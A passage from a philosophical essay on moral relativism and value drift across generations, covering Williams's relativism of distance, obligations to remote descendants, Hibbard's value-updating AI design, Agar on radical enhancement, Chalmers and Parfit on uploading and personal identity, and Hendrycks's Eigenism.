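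A relativist could also stop the drift by fixing what is right for a community at some early stage of its history. The philosopher Joseph Raz describes this option, which would bind generation 41 to norms 1 to 40 even though it accepts none of them. Sodoma considers this a peculiar form of relativism, since moral truth would differ between communities but take no account of changes in their ways of life. The option would be more attractive if later norms were always better applications of earlier ones, as when people extend an existing protection to those it had left out. Philip Kitcher gives a counterexample. Under an ancient rule of retaliation, the penalty for killing someone's son could be the death of the killer's own son, whereas later law punishes only the killer. This change replaced one idea of who may suffer for a crime with another, rather than extending a protection to more people.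 Generation 1 also comes first only because the example starts there, and its ancestors presumably had other norms.

### Outlooks too distant to judge

Williams rejected the relativism once popular among anthropologists, but he defended a limited form, the relativism of distance. On this view, it is appropriate to call another outlook right or wrong only if that outlook is a real option for us. An outlook is a real option for a group if its members could adopt it in their actual historical circumstances, without losing their grip on reality, and could afterwards make sense of having done so. Otherwise, the group's confrontation with the outlook is merely notional. Williams's examples of outlooks that are no longer real options include those of a Bronze Age chief and a medieval samurai.

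He thought that ordinary relativism, by contrast, always comes too early or too late. It is too early before two groups meet, because neither thinks of itself as "we", and too late afterwards, because "there is a new 'we' to be negotiated". Each generation meets and negotiates with the next, but generations 1 and 41 never meet or negotiate with each other.

Generation 2's outlook is plainly a real option for generation 1, whose members would have to exchange only one norm, but generation 41's presumably is not. Yet no generation in between seems to be the first whose outlook is merely notional, because one more unfamiliar norm can hardly turn a code people could live by into one they could not. Williams accepted that being a real option is a matter of degree, so he could say that appraisal gradually becomes less appropriate along the series. This avoids the sorites argument, but someone in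 generation 1 who wonders whether to condemn generation 21 learns only that it would be somewhat inappropriate.

The phrase "go over to" is also ambiguous. The community did reach generation 41's outlook, through forty steps that its members could presumably make sense of. If that counts as going over, every outlook in the series is a real option. But Williams was asking what a group could live by in its actual circumstances, and generation 1 could not adopt forty new norms at once. So each generation's outlook can be a real option for the generation just before it, even though generation 41's outlook is not a real option for generation 1.

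Miranda Fricker, in *The Relativism of Blame and Williams’ Relativism of Distance* (2010), argues that the test draws the line in a different place from where Williams wanted it. He held that all confrontations between cultures today are real, but she doubts that a group of Western liberals could genuinely take up the moral outlook of a Yemeni village. People today also could not live as the Victorians did only about five to seven generations ago, denying women the vote and feeling ashamed to show their ankles, but Williams did not claim that we cannot judge the Victorians. If the test is as strict as Fricker thinks, an outlook in the 40-norm series could become notional while more than 30 of the original norms remained in force.

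Fricker also sees no reason why our right to judge an outlook should depend on whether we could convert to it. People who have never practised human sacrifice can recognise it as the deliberate killing of a captive and condemn it without misunderstanding anything. Williams accepted this for contemporary societies, and he also allowed that we can call distant past societies just or unjust. Fricker finds the exception for justice arbitrary. Heysse (2010), in *Bernard Williams on the History of Ethical Views and Practices*, cites Williams's reason for it, that some of those societies had conceptions of justice themselves. But Fricker points out that many other moral concepts also have a long history, so the same reason would support many more exceptions.

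She suspects that Williams's real concern was blame. In her example, a schoolmaster caned boys some decades ago, when nearly everyone considered it proper discipline. What he did was bad, but she thinks it would be inappropriate to blame him, because he was in no position to know better. This seems a better way to treat generation 41. If its members let machines replace humanity, they act wrongly by generation 1's standards. But they grew up five hundred years after their community abandoned the norm against it, so generation 1 could hardly blame them for not thinking of that norm.

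According to Heysse, a present-day outlook that we could never adopt still confronts us in a real way, because we have to share a planet with its supporters. He concludes that the distinction does not depend on whether we could adopt the outlook. He also mentions an objection by Jack Meiland and Susan Mendus, who ask why we should suspend judgment on a past social system if we would have to judge the same system if it still existed.

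Williams's examples, such as life in the Bronze Age, come from the past, which nobody can change. In contrast, although generation 1 cannot adopt generation 41's outlook, what it teaches its children can affect whether anyone ever holds that outlook. If appraisal gets its point from our practical concerns, as Williams thought, generation 1 has more reason to judge generation 41 than generation 41 has to judge generation 1. Generation 1's influence is weak, though, because each generation brings up only the next.

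### Obligations to remote generations

Whether we owe remote descendants anything may also depend on how far their values have drifted. Martin Golding defended such a view in *Obligations to Future Generations* (1972). According to Hubin's summary in *Justice and Future Generations* (1976), Golding holds that we have obligations to later generations because, and only to the extent that, they belong to our moral community. Golding ties membership to a shared social ideal, a conception of a good life in society.

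Godofsky (2010) reads Golding as excluding all future generations because members form a moral community by explicit contract. This reading fits poorly with Hubin's summary, where the words "to the extent that" leave room for nearer generations to belong. The historian Katrina Forrester cites Golding's paper as an example of how philosophers who began to consider the future in this period focused mainly on the short term.

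In the 40-norm example, generation 1 would have obligations to its children and probably its grandchildren, but perhaps none to generation 41. Hubin complains that Golding's account leads to "an odd and undesirable form of relativism", though he does not explain why. On that account, whether we owe people anything would, oddly, depend on what they value. Someone in generation 41 needs clean water as much as anyone in generation 1, whatever she thinks of norms 1 to 40. Golding's argument is more convincing about goods whose value depends on shared ideals. If generation 1 saved to build a temple for its distant descendants, they might have no use for it.

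De-Shalit (1998) also suggests in *Future generations, obligations to* that obligations can rest on a sense of community that extends into the future. This sense of community might survive value drift better than a shared ideal would, since people can feel attached to descendants whose opinions they would dislike.

The economist Howarth, in *Intergenerational Justice and the Chain of Obligation* (1992), argues that we have obligations to remote generations that don't depend on their sharing anything with us. We are obliged to provide for the children alive today, they will be obliged to provide for their own children, and so on indefinitely. If we ruin the conditions of life for later generations, we wrong our own children, because they will be unable to meet their obligation and still live well.

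Drift can break this chain too. Suppose norm 30 requires parents to provide for their children, and generation 30 is the last to accept it. Relative to its own standards, generation 31 then owes generation 32 nothing, so damage to the environment does not prevent generation 31 from meeting any obligation to generation 32. A relativist can reply that generation 31 still has the obligation relative to generation 1's standards. But if the relativist judges each generation by its own standards, Howarth's argument stops at generation 31. The argument is less vulnerable to drift if parents' duties to their children do not depend on anyone's code.

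### An AI that serves an evolving humanity

The computer scientist Bill Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015) treats drifting values as a design problem. It describes an AI system that predicts possible futures and chooses its actions according to how much people value those futures. D is the set of people whose values count. The system estimates the value u, between 0 and 1, that each member of D would give to a future, and scores the future by the average of f(u) over D. The function f rises more steeply when u is low, so helping the least satisfied people counts for more.

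The people alive when the system makes its choice judge the possible futures. If it asked the people of the future instead, it could get high scores by altering them or by creating people who were easy to please. But a system that always consulted generation 1 would still enforce norms 1 to 40 when nobody accepted any of them. Hibbard thinks people would regard that as a catastrophe, and asks whether we would want the prejudices of past centuries to govern our world today. He therefore proposes that the system regularly relearn human values, perhaps at every time step, so that the people alive at each moment judge the future.

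Generation 1 would not recommend this updating, because by its standards a system that will one day ignore norm 20 is worse than one that never will. Hibbard accepts this and makes updating part of the system's definition, whether or not the current values favour it. His question about past centuries is persuasive because we judge those centuries by our own standards. Generation 41 could ask the same question about us and find it just as persuasive, even if its values were no better than ours. Hibbard's stronger reason for updating is the risk that a powerful system will come into conflict with the people who have to live under it.

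He also suggests that the existing members of D decide by consensus, at each step, who counts as human at the next, so that beings "created by novel means" could join if they deserved to. This turns the descent version into a procedure that starts with generation 1. Members who die would stay in the calculation with a value of 0, because a system that dropped them might raise its average by letting unhappy people die. Generation 1 would therefore remain in D but no longer influence the system's choices.

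The procedure gives a definite answer about who belongs when there is a consensus. A community as divided as those Sodoma describes may often have no consensus, and Hibbard does not say who would be admitted in that case.

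## Humans enhanced until they are a different species

Generation 41 shared none of its ancestors' norms, but its members were still plainly human. Enhancement could change people's bodies and minds until it was unclear whether they belonged to our species. The philosopher Nicholas Agar thinks that people changed this much would lose much of what humans value. He argues against radical enhancement in *Humanity's End* (2010). In *Thoughts about our species' future* (2010), he describes it as raising human abilities far beyond what is currently possible. A radically enhanced person might be far cleverer than Einstein, for example, or live far longer than Jeanne Calment, who died at 122. Agar accepts moderate enhancement, such as a genetic change that lets someone compete with today's elite athletes.

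### The argument premise by premise

Agar relies on species-relativism, the view that members of one species may rightly value experiences and ways of living that have no value for members of another. Chimpanzees pick lice out of each other's hair and use sticks to eat ants, and Bronstein (2010), in a *Book review* of *Humanity's End*, knows few humans who take great joy in either. John Danaher reconstructed the argument in *The Species-Relativist Argument* (2011), on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, after reading the book's first two chapters:

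1. Humans should do what promotes or honours their values, and should not do what fails to.
2. Some experiences and ways of living that members of one species rightly value may have no value for members of another.
3. Radical enhancement may produce beings who are not human.
4. Therefore, the lives that radically enhanced beings lead may have no value for humans.
5. Therefore, humans should not pursue radical enhancement.

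Danaher supplied premise 1 himself, because Agar leaves it unstated. Premises 2 and 3 are only about what may happen, so they support a flat prohibition only if a risk is enough to justify one. Agar thinks it is, and appeals to the precautionary principle. Under this principle, even a small chance of a particularly bad outcome is a reason not to adopt a policy unless its defenders can show that the outcome will not occur. Danaher has no serious objection, but he points out, following Neil Manson, that the principle is only a template. Anyone who uses it has to specify what counts as damage, how well established the link to the damage must be, and what remedy to adopt.

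It is hard to say what the damage would be here. Chimpanzees' ways of living have little value for humans, yet it is no misfortune for us that chimpanzees exist. It might be bad for humans, though, to turn into beings of another kind, or give way to them, and so lose things they care about. Agar describes several such losses. Jane Austen's fiction matters to us because of what we learn from it about human beings, and it might mean little to someone with a vastly greater intellect. Parents might no longer understand their children's achievements. Sport might suffer too, because Agar thinks people watch 1,500-metre runners, although a car could cover the distance faster, because they can imagine themselves in a runner's place. These would all be losses by human standards, but Agar could describe each of them without mentioning species.

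### Value for a kind of being

Species-relativism has the same structure as group relativism. It takes "valuable" to be short for "valuable for members of species S", much as Velleman takes "wrong" to be short for "wrong for members of a community". Danaher asks why we shouldn't switch to a perspective from which posthuman life has value, if it lacks value only from a human one. Agar answers that boundaries between species are more likely to matter morally than boundaries between cultures. He does not accept cultural relativism, but he thinks that people who reject it because biology shapes morality should be open to the idea that different biologies can produce different moralities.

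Group relativism is about right and wrong, whereas Agar is mainly concerned with which lives are good for a being to live. Falao (2016), in *From Humanity to Posthumanity*, explains that Agar distinguished in a 2007 essay between universal values, which do not depend on who is judging, and local values, which do. A person's moral status is a universal value, while the special value people place on their own children is local. The sociologist James Hughes, in *Hughes, Bostrom Respond to Agar in Hastings Center Report* (2007), quotes Agar as holding that moral status "cannot be denied to posthumans".

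Agar is therefore a relativist about only part of ethics. If enhanced people killed everyone else, he could call this wrong without asking whose standards applied. But if unenhanced humans died out because enhanced people had more children, he could say that something of value to humans had disappeared, though the enhanced people need not regard it as a loss.

A species also probably doesn't have standards in the way a society does. In *Destiny and Desire*, Blackford (2021) grants that humans throughout history have valued the security of their societies, loved their kin and felt some empathy for strangers. Beyond this minimum he finds a great deal of disagreement, some of it apparently permanent even within a single society. He suggests that Agar would have a stronger argument if he appealed to values he shares with his readers. The relevant group would then be much smaller than the species,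 and some of its members might welcome radical enhancement.

### Interbreeding as the test of who is human

Agar counts someone as human if she belongs to *Homo sapiens*, and he uses the biological species concept to decide who does. *Biological species* describes a species, on this concept, as a group of natural populations that can interbreed and that are reproductively isolated from other such groups. Agar thinks there is a good chance that radical enhancement would create reproductive barriers and so produce beings who were not human. The biological species concept is one of more than twenty definitions of "species" that biologists have offered, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

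Suppose each generation adds one engineered change to its genes, and two people can have fertile children only if they differ by at most ten changes. Parents and children differ by one, so each generation can interbreed with the next. With stored eggs and sperm, generation 1 could interbreed with generation 11, and generation 11 with generation 21. But generations 1 and 21 differ by twenty changes, so they could not interbreed.

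Suppose people could interbreed only with those up to ten generations away. If the ability to interbreed made two generations the same species, generation 11 would be the same species as both generation 1 and generation 21, but generations 1 and 21 would be different species. This is impossible if "same species" works like "same height", since two people who are each the same height as a third must be the same height as each other. A relativist could avoid the contradiction by measuring everything from generation 1, which would make generation 11 the last human one. But people in generation 11 could measure from their own generation and count generation 21 as human, and it is not obvious why our starting point should be better than theirs. The sharp limit of ten generations is also artificial, since fertility would more likely decline gradually and leave borderline cases.

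Alternatively, a chain of interbreeding could be enough for membership in the same species. Agar's treatment of infertile people fits this view, since he counts them as human partly because of their family ties to the rest of the population. Family ties also connect generation 1 to generation 21 and every generation after it. But if a chain is enough, a population that changes together never stops being human, and premise 3 is false for that population. A new species would appear only if some people enhanced themselves and others chose not to, until the two lines could no longer interbreed.

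Blackford explains that the concept of a species is meant to account for how sexually reproducing organisms that live at the same time in the wild fall into mostly separate groups. Biologists did not design it for long successions of generations that never coexist, so biology may not determine whether generation 21 is human.

Even for people who do coexist, the test gives uncertain results. Blackford objects that the barriers Agar predicts are mainly psychological, and perhaps no greater than those between people of different cultures or classes today. People who did not age might tend to party and marry among themselves, as wealthy people in Hollywood do, without cutting themselves off entirely from others. Technology might also remove the barriers. Agar acknowledges that the techniques that put fish genes into tomatoes could put them into humans, but replies that species depend on what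 happens in nature, not on what might happen in a laboratory. Falao objects that human technology is part of nature. Agar could answer that he means reproduction without technical help, but this would be a strange way to decide who belonged to the same species in a society where most people conceived their children in laboratories.

### What the species line leaves out

Suppose instead that each generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, and that nothing else changes. After 25 generations people would be more than ten times as intelligent as their ancestors, and after 73 more than a thousand times, though it is unclear what such figures would mean. They might find Austen's novels as dull as we find a toddler's picture book. But if they could still have children with unenhanced humans, they would be human by Agar's test. Conversely, a minor rearrangement of chromosomes might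 make a group a different species by preventing its members from having children with anyone else, without changing their interests or their ability to enjoy Austen.

In his letter in *Hughes, Bostrom Respond to Agar*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom gives a more direct reason to doubt that we have reason to value only what our species can attain. He argues that only beings with posthuman capacities can fully realise some human values. He illustrates this with David Lewis's theory of value, on which, roughly, something is a value for you if you would desire to desire it when perfectly acquainted with it and thinking as clearly as possible. This theory bases value on human dispositions but allows that we may value things we cannot yet grasp. Bostrom's plainest example is health, since people still want to avoid cancer after they turn seventy. If medicine eliminated lethal diseases and other causes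 of death stayed the same, he says, life expectancy would rise to about a thousand years.

Agar argued that if humans need not adopt the values of dogs, whose sense of smell is better than ours, they need not adopt the values of posthumans either. Bostrom agrees that we have no general reason to defer to posthumans, who may be wrong about values or may have different ones. His claim is about what we find when we examine our own values. According to Falao, Agar replied that Lewis's theory should clarify the values we already have, not those we would acquire after an enhancement. This is a fair answer to Bostrom's example of eight-dimensional chess, which nobody now wants to play. It is less convincing about health, because people already want to be healthy, and Agar himself lists the elimination of horrible diseases among the universal values.

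Blackford adds that human values need not include remaining human, because it may be natural for humans to chafe at their limitations. An essay on *species identity* similarly argues that if our descendants tortured children as an art form, and a rival species with no human ancestors supported what we care about most, we should side with the rival species.

Falao also accuses Agar of circular reasoning, because Agar seems to tell humans to preserve human experiences simply because they are human. The charge is not quite right, since "these experiences matter to us" is a different claim from "we should stay as we are" and gives it some support. Falao is more persuasive when he asks what makes the boundary between species a moral one. He notes that a posthuman could argue in the same way for staying posthuman. A relativist can accept this, since she expects each side to be right by its own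 standards, but she has no answer for someone who cannot tell whether he is human or posthuman.

### From species to transformative change

Agar relied less on the species boundary in his next book, *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014). It defends what he calls the anthropocentric ideal, a policy of judging enhancements by human standards and not simply by how much they increase our capacities. Blackford thinks this may be essentially the same idea as species-relativism. He finds that the book relies more on the concept of transformative change, which alters someone so much that she has good reason to value her experiences and achievements quite differently afterwards. She may later be glad she made a choice that was a mistake by her earlier values.

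A review of *Truly Human Enhancement* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* describes how Agar illustrates this with the film *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*. Aliens take over sleeping humans, who keep their memories but adopt the aliens' values, and then try to convert everyone else. The reviewer remarks that anti-Communists in the 1950s and segregationists in the American South also thought that their opponents had been brainwashed. The comparison shows that a change can threaten people's deepest values and still be an improvement. Agar needs some way to distinguish such improvements from changes like the one in the film. He can't rely on whether people are satisfied after they change, because the converts in the film are satisfied too.

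The 2014 book also makes a moral argument that does not depend on species-relative value. Agar worries that people with radically enhanced minds would have a higher moral status than ordinary persons, much as persons now have a higher status than cats. Anyone who could save only one of the two from a burning building would have to save the enhanced person, and enhanced people might sacrifice ordinary ones for important goals. The reviewer replies that beings with better moral judgment might decide that humans have underrated animals, and treat both animals and ordinary people more kindly.

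This change of emphasis avoids some of the difficulties about interbreeding, since a change can be transformative whether or not it creates a new species, but it does not remove vagueness. According to the reviewer, Agar accepts that the line between moderate and radical enhancement is somewhat vague, and argues only that we should reject clear cases of radical enhancement. That is reasonable for someone offered a thousandfold increase in intelligence tomorrow, but nobody in a gradual series is offered one. Each increase of 10 per cent is close to what was possible for the generation before, so every step counts as moderate if "currently possible" means possible at the time. The outcome counts as radical only if we compare it with what is possible today.

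### Whether going slowly helps

Danaher asked Agar why people could not become posthuman gradually, with each stage keeping strong links to the one before. Agar (2014), in *Letter from Agar to Danaher on latest IEET articles*, agreed that abrupt change is more frightening, but compared gradual change to dementia. People have reason to prevent dementia even when it develops slowly, because they do not want the condition it leads to.

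The comparison with dementia is a good answer to anyone who thinks that small steps make a bad outcome acceptable, but it does not show that becoming posthuman is a bad outcome. Dementia damages people's ability to judge their lives, whereas an enhanced person would keep that ability and might even judge better. Agar nonetheless believes that a large gain in intelligence could resemble a large loss, because either can separate people from what they love. In Falao's summary, Agar gives the example of ten-year-old Johnny, who loves model aeroplanes and has a crush on Mandy, who loves them too. Thirty years later, Johnny has probably lost interest in both Mandy and the aeroplanes.

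Most people think that Johnny should grow up anyway. Bostrom and Toby Ord infer that it may likewise be good for adults to go on developing. Agar replies in his letter that children generally want to become adults, and that their choices should answer to their better-informed adult selves. He says the same would hold for adults who expected radical cognitive enhancement, but that adults who don't expect it can reject the authority of an imagined posthuman judge. His argument therefore depends heavily on what people expect. In a society that took enhancement for granted, this reason for rejecting the judge would no longer apply, even though posthuman life would be no better than before.

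Agar is more accepting of gradual change when it takes place over generations. Near the end of *Humanity's End*, in a passage that Falao quotes, Agar considers the biologist Julian Huxley's proposal that humanity should direct its own evolution. Over many generations, this could lead to beings who are not properly human. But Agar thinks that because the change would be gradual, people could still relate to their children and fellow citizens in ways compatible with human values.

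The two answers are consistent if they concern different losses. Someone with dementia loses what she valued, but nobody in Huxley's series has to lose anything. Parents would understand their children, who differed from them only slightly, and the first generation would never meet the last. Gradual change can therefore preserve relationships, since they are mostly between people whose lives overlap. Austen's novels would still lose their value for the last generation if nobody could see the point of them by then.

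Danaher also asked about children whose parents had genetically altered them to be posthuman from birth. Agar conceded that these children, born into a society of posthumans, would not face the problems he had raised. "There's nothing objectively inferior about being posthuman," he wrote, and he said the same of being a chimpanzee, but he thought his own values made it imprudent for him to become either. He added that some parents may reasonably prefer human children, with whom they can have a worthwhile relationship.

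This concession matters for succession because all the changes across a series of generations might be made before birth. Nobody would then begin life as a human and end it as a posthuman, so Agar's warning about what it is prudent to become would apply to no one. His point about parents would also have little force if each generation resembled the next closely enough. That leaves the preference of people alive today for descendants who share their interests. This preference may be reasonable, but Agar's appeal to "my particular values" makes it look relative to individuals more than to a species.

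### Values that allow for their own revision

Blackford thinks that we have to choose by our present values, as Agar does, but he describes those values differently. They would count against all transformative change if they included a wish that they themselves should never change, and he doubts that this wish is universal or even common. People regularly make choices that they know will alter what they care about, such as having children, joining the army or training as a doctor. Many also value their society's openness to new ideas. Blackford observes that if our ancestors had foreseen how attitudes to sex and war would change, they might have prevented changes that now seem beneficial. (They seem beneficial by our standards, of course, as with Hibbard's question about past centuries.)

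On this account, dementia and enhancement may differ even if both are gradual, because people's present values may be compatible with enhancement but hardly with dementia. Even so, people who are open to some changes need not be open to all of them. Blackford borrows the philosopher Agnes Callard's contrast between aspiring to a role and setting out on an open-ended adventure. A woman who decides to become a doctor aspires to a role, and she has seen what doctors are like. Nobody has yet been radically enhanced, so there are no examples to learn from, and Blackford regards choosing radical enhancement as a high-risk adventure.

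He therefore recommends reaching radical enhancement through moderate enhancement, with pauses to assess the results and decide whether to continue. Agar and Blackford agree about speed more than they seem to. Blackford values small steps because they give people information and a chance to stop, and neither thinks a bad result becomes acceptable merely because it came about gradually.

The pauses would work best against harms that people could recognise. Blackford is particularly concerned that humans and posthumans might stop feeling spontaneous empathy for one another, which could lead to hostility and civil strife. If an early enhancement weakened that empathy, people could notice and turn back. But people would conduct each review using the values they held by then, and those who had already lost some empathy might care less about losing the rest. Blackford's proposal that enhancement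 should not undermine our present social bonds would guard against this only if later generations still treated it as binding.

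## A person uploaded a few neurons at a time

Unlike Agar's enhancements, which change what people can do and enjoy, uploading could leave someone's abilities, memories and values exactly as they were and change only what her mind runs on. In *Mind Uploading*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2014) argues that the safest way to upload someone is gradually. In his method, a tiny robot attaches itself to a single neuron and learns to simulate its behaviour and connections. Once the simulation is good enough, the robot takes the neuron's place, perhaps passing the processing to a computer by radio. It then moves on to other neurons, until artificial parts do everything the brain used to do.

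Chalmers assumes that each new part responds to its neighbours exactly as the old one did. The person would then behave as she would have without the procedure, and would still say that she was conscious. He thinks she would probably be right. If consciousness disappeared, it would have to vanish at a single replacement or fade over many. It is hard to believe that replacing one neuron could end consciousness. If it faded, she would lose her colour vision, for example, while sincerely insisting that nothing had changed. Philosophers who think that only living things can be conscious reject this conclusion, and on their view an upload might have no interests to respect.

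### Dave's hundred months

A conscious upload might still be a new person who has taken the old one's place. Chalmers imagines that someone called Dave has 1 per cent of his brain replaced every month for 100 months, and argues as follows:

1. Each month, the person after the replacement is the same person as the one before it.
2. If this is true of every month, the person after 100 months is Dave.
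3. Therefore, the person after 100 months is Dave.

Identity, unlike resemblance, carries over any number of steps, because if a is b and b is c, then a is c. The second premise is therefore secure, and a critic has to reject the first. But if replacing 1 per cent of a brain can end a person, there seems to be no reason why replacing a single neuron could not. Neurons die in everyone's brain, so perhaps we have all died several times without noticing.

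The main objection is that this is a sorites argument, and that survival comes in degrees. On this view, Dave survives each month to a large degree but the whole process to a much smaller one, so he dies gradually rather than in any particular month. Chalmers answers that it is unclear why we should think Dave is slowly dying when he might equally be surviving throughout. The objection would also suggest that the ordinary turnover of matter in our brains is slowly killing us.

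This is a fairly good answer, because a sorites argument has to end in something clearly false. A centenarian is clearly not a child, but the fully uploaded person may still be Dave. Philosophers disagree about a closely related case, in which a machine destroys a traveller's body and builds an exact copy elsewhere out of new matter. In a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers, 38 per cent accepted or leaned towards the view that the traveller survives, and 31 per cent accepted or leaned towards the view that she dies.

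Chalmers's argument is weaker when he extends it to sudden uploading. He reasons that if Dave could survive a process that took years, he could presumably survive one that took hours, then minutes, then seconds, and that it is hard to see why an instant should be different. This is another argument by small steps, and Chalmers concedes that the last step may matter, because an instant replacement has no intermediate stages between the old brain and the new one.

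### From Derek Parfit to Greta Garbo

Dave's memories and character never change, but Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, describes a series of operations in which a patient's do. At one end, surgeons do nothing to the patient. In the next case, they replace a few of his cells, and he wakes up with a taste for acting and a few apparent memories of Greta Garbo's life. In each later case, they replace more cells, and the person who wakes up is more like Garbo. At the far end, they destroy his brain and body and use new matter to make a replica of Garbo as she was at 30. Parfit calls this the Combined Spectrum, because physical and psychological connections weaken together.

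Chalmers's first premise is plausible because Dave's mental life stays the same from beginning to end, not because each step is small. If a small replacement could never end a person, the replica of Garbo would be Parfit, and she clearly isn't.

Parfit thinks that either the Combined Spectrum has a sharp borderline, where a few more cells make the difference between life and death, or the question "Will that person be me?" has no answer in the middle cases. He thinks a sharp borderline would require each of us to be something indivisible, such as a soul, and finds no good evidence that we are. He therefore accepts the second option and calls the question empty. Someone who knew all the physical and psychological facts about a middle case would know everything that happened, even without knowing whether to call the resulting person "Parfit".

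He compares this with a club that stops meeting. Some years later, a few of its members start a club with the same name and rules. If the old club had no rule about reconvening, and no law settles the matter, it is neither true nor false that this is the same club.

Many people accept this about clubs but not about themselves. Pomona College's *Parfit's combined spectrum* presents Bernard Williams's objection that we cannot imagine a case in which it is indeterminate who someone is. If the person who wakes up tomorrow will be in pain, it seems that either I will feel that pain or I won't. Parfit, in *The Unimportance of Identity*, admits that his view is hard to believe for this reason. He agrees that whether a creature is in pain is never a merely verbal question, but replies that in the middle cases someone will definitely feel the pain, and the only open question is whether to call that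 person "me". This reply will satisfy only those who already think that a person's existence consists only in a body and a series of mental and physical events. The objection is much weaker for groups, because the question of who will feel a pain does not arise for a group as such.

### Vague things and vague words

Some philosophers doubt that identity can be indeterminate. The best-known argument is in Gareth Evans's *Can There Be Vague Objects?*, which asks whether the world itself could contain objects with fuzzy boundaries. Evans supposes that it is indeterminate whether a is b. Then b has the property of being indeterminately identical to a. But a lacks this property, because a is definitely identical to itself. If a and b differ in any property, a is not b, so their identity was not indeterminate. Nathan Salmon gave a similar argument.

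People still make identity statements that seem to have no definite truth value, such as "London is the area inside the M25 motorway." Many philosophers conclude that this indeterminacy lies in our words. Nobody has decided which of many precise areas with slightly different edges "London" names. Each of those areas either is or is not the area inside the M25, so nothing has the peculiar property that Evans's argument requires. David Lewis thought Evans was arguing for this view, according to a University of Manchester page about Lewis's letters. But *Gareth Evans's argument against vague identity* reports that some commentators think Evans deliberately constructed an invalid argument to show that believers in vague objects could not explain what was wrong with it.

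Evans's argument does not apply to "This upload is one of us", because that is not an identity statement. "The community of 2600 is our community" is an identity statement, and it can be indeterminate if nobody has decided which of several possible lines of succession "our community" refers to. Parfit would find this indeterminacy reassuring, because he argues that if one fact just consists in others, only those other facts can matter in themselves, since "what matters is reality, not how it is described".

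A group relativist cannot be so relaxed, because on her view the truth of a moral judgment depends on what "us" covers. Suikkanen argues in *Parfit on Personal Identity and Ethical Theories* that there is a similar tension in Parfit's own work, since some of the moral theories he later defended seem to need a determinate notion of personal identity. If Parfit is right about what matters, the relativist should ask which underlying facts, such as a shared upbringing or shared needs, could give successors a say in our standards, instead of asking whether they are really us.

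### Surviving and belonging

Even if Dave survives uploading, he may not remain a member of his community. A woman who emigrates from Norway to Argentina as a child and never speaks Norwegian again is still the same person, but she may no longer belong to the community she was born into. Survival is not necessary for membership either, since children join a community as new people. If uploading killed Dave and created a new person with his memories, that person might still belong as a newcomer.

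People usually keep their membership until something ends it, so Dave's survival seems to create at least a presumption that he is still a member. But life after uploading could resemble emigration. Chalmers suggests that people may have to give up their biological brains if they want to match the speed of machines. If Dave's upload thought a thousand times faster than he used to, he would live through almost three years between talking to his family one evening and talking to them again the next. He would probably spend most of that time with other fast uploads.

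The accounts of community disagree about Dave. Velleman requires members to interact regularly, which would make Dave a borderline member at best. He still shares the culture of the people who brought him up, which is Patten's criterion. On Copp's theory, his membership depends largely on whether he still needs what they need. An upload who runs at ordinary speed in an artificial body and goes home for dinner every day is a much clearer member than Dave, although the surgeons did the same thing to both brains. Conversely, someone from the middle of the Combined Spectrum, who is neither clearly Parfit nor clearly anyone else, could settle in a village and become a clear member of its community.

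Belief also affects survival and membership differently. Chalmers predicts that once people have uploaded friends who behave normally, the idea that uploading kills will seem "faintly ridiculous". This would not show that the friends had survived, since everyone could be wrong. But being accepted is often part of what makes someone a member of a group. A community could also adopt a rule about uploads before any exist, just as Parfit's club could have had a rule about reconvening. That would make the boundary clearer for present humans, though a later community that included uploads might change the rule.

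### Two halves that both say "we"

Uploading does not have to destroy the original brain. If a scanner copied Dave's brain without harming it, there would be two people, whom Chalmers calls BioDave and DigiDave. Each would remember Dave's life, but they cannot both be Dave, because they would then be the same person as each other, and they could be in different places and want different things.

It is natural to say that BioDave is Dave and DigiDave is a copy. If so, it is hard to see how destroying the original brain could turn the copy into Dave, which is an argument that destructive uploading is a kind of death. Chalmers thinks the best reply is to treat copying as a case in which one person divides. He follows Parfit, who imagines surgeons transplanting each half of his brain into a different body. Parfit would survive if only one transplant succeeded. If both succeeded, he could not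 be both of the resulting people, and nothing could make him one rather than the other. Yet he would be related to each of them just as he would be to a sole survivor, so Parfit asks, "How could a double success be a failure?" He concludes that identity is not what matters in survival.

A population can divide in the same way. Suppose half of a community of ten million people upload themselves. Both halves remember the same history, keep the same laws and call themselves "we". Decades later, the uploads decide to cover the farmland with solar panels and let the biological population dwindle. The biological half condemns this. Like the two heirs of French culture, both halves continue the original community, but they cannot both be identical with it, because a single community would then both permit and forbid the same policy. Parfit gives the political example of the French Socialist Party,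 which split in 1881. He thinks that, given certain further details, it is an empty question whether the party ceased to exist or continued as one of the two new parties.

A relativist might look for a rule that selects one heir, such as a closest-continuer theory, on which a person survives as whichever later being is most closely related to her. This would probably favour the biological half of the divided population, because it has changed less. But if the biological half died out, the uploads would become the closest continuer, and their approval of the policy would become our approval. That is a good reason to reject the rule, because it would let the uploads gain the authority to excuse what they did by getting rid of the only people who could overrule them.

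Treating the halves as a single community with divided opinions does not work well either. If the majority view determined the community's standards, each upload could copy itself once, and the uploads would have two-thirds of the votes.

More plausibly, there have been two communities since the split. Under speaker's-group relativism, the biological people speak truly when they call the policy wrong, and the uploads speak truly when they deny it. Under agent's-group relativism, only the uploads' standards determine whether the uploads act wrongly. This is bleak for the biological people, whose objections may be true and still give the uploads no reason to stop.

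But the two halves share a past, unlike Harman's Martians and humans. Suppose that before the split, everyone promised never to take anyone else's farmland. Each upload remembers making that promise. If psychological continuity is what matters in survival, as Parfit thinks, it could plausibly preserve obligations as well. The biological half can then criticise the uploads by a standard that the uploads once accepted, and perhaps still do. This criticism becomes less effective as new uploads join who never made the promise.

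### Eigenism and belonging by degrees

Instead of asking whether each half is the original community, one could ask how much of the original each half carries on. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks (2026), in *Eigenism*, proposes a theory of this kind, mainly to work out what an AI that can be copied or merged has reason to care about. It treats an agent's identity as a pattern of information, including memories, values and relationships, which other beings can carry to different degrees. The agent then has reason to maximise

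S = Σ c(i) × w(i),

where w(i) is the wellbeing of being i and c(i), its connectedness, is the share of the agent's pattern that i carries. In the simplest version, all who carry a piece of information divide the credit for it equally, so a memory that only two people share counts for far more than a language that millions speak. By Hendrycks's estimate, which he calls illustrative because it depends on informed guesses, a typical person carries about 58 per cent of her own pattern. Her spouse carries about 9 per cent, a close AI companion 7 per cent if it is sentient, and a best friend 2 per cent.

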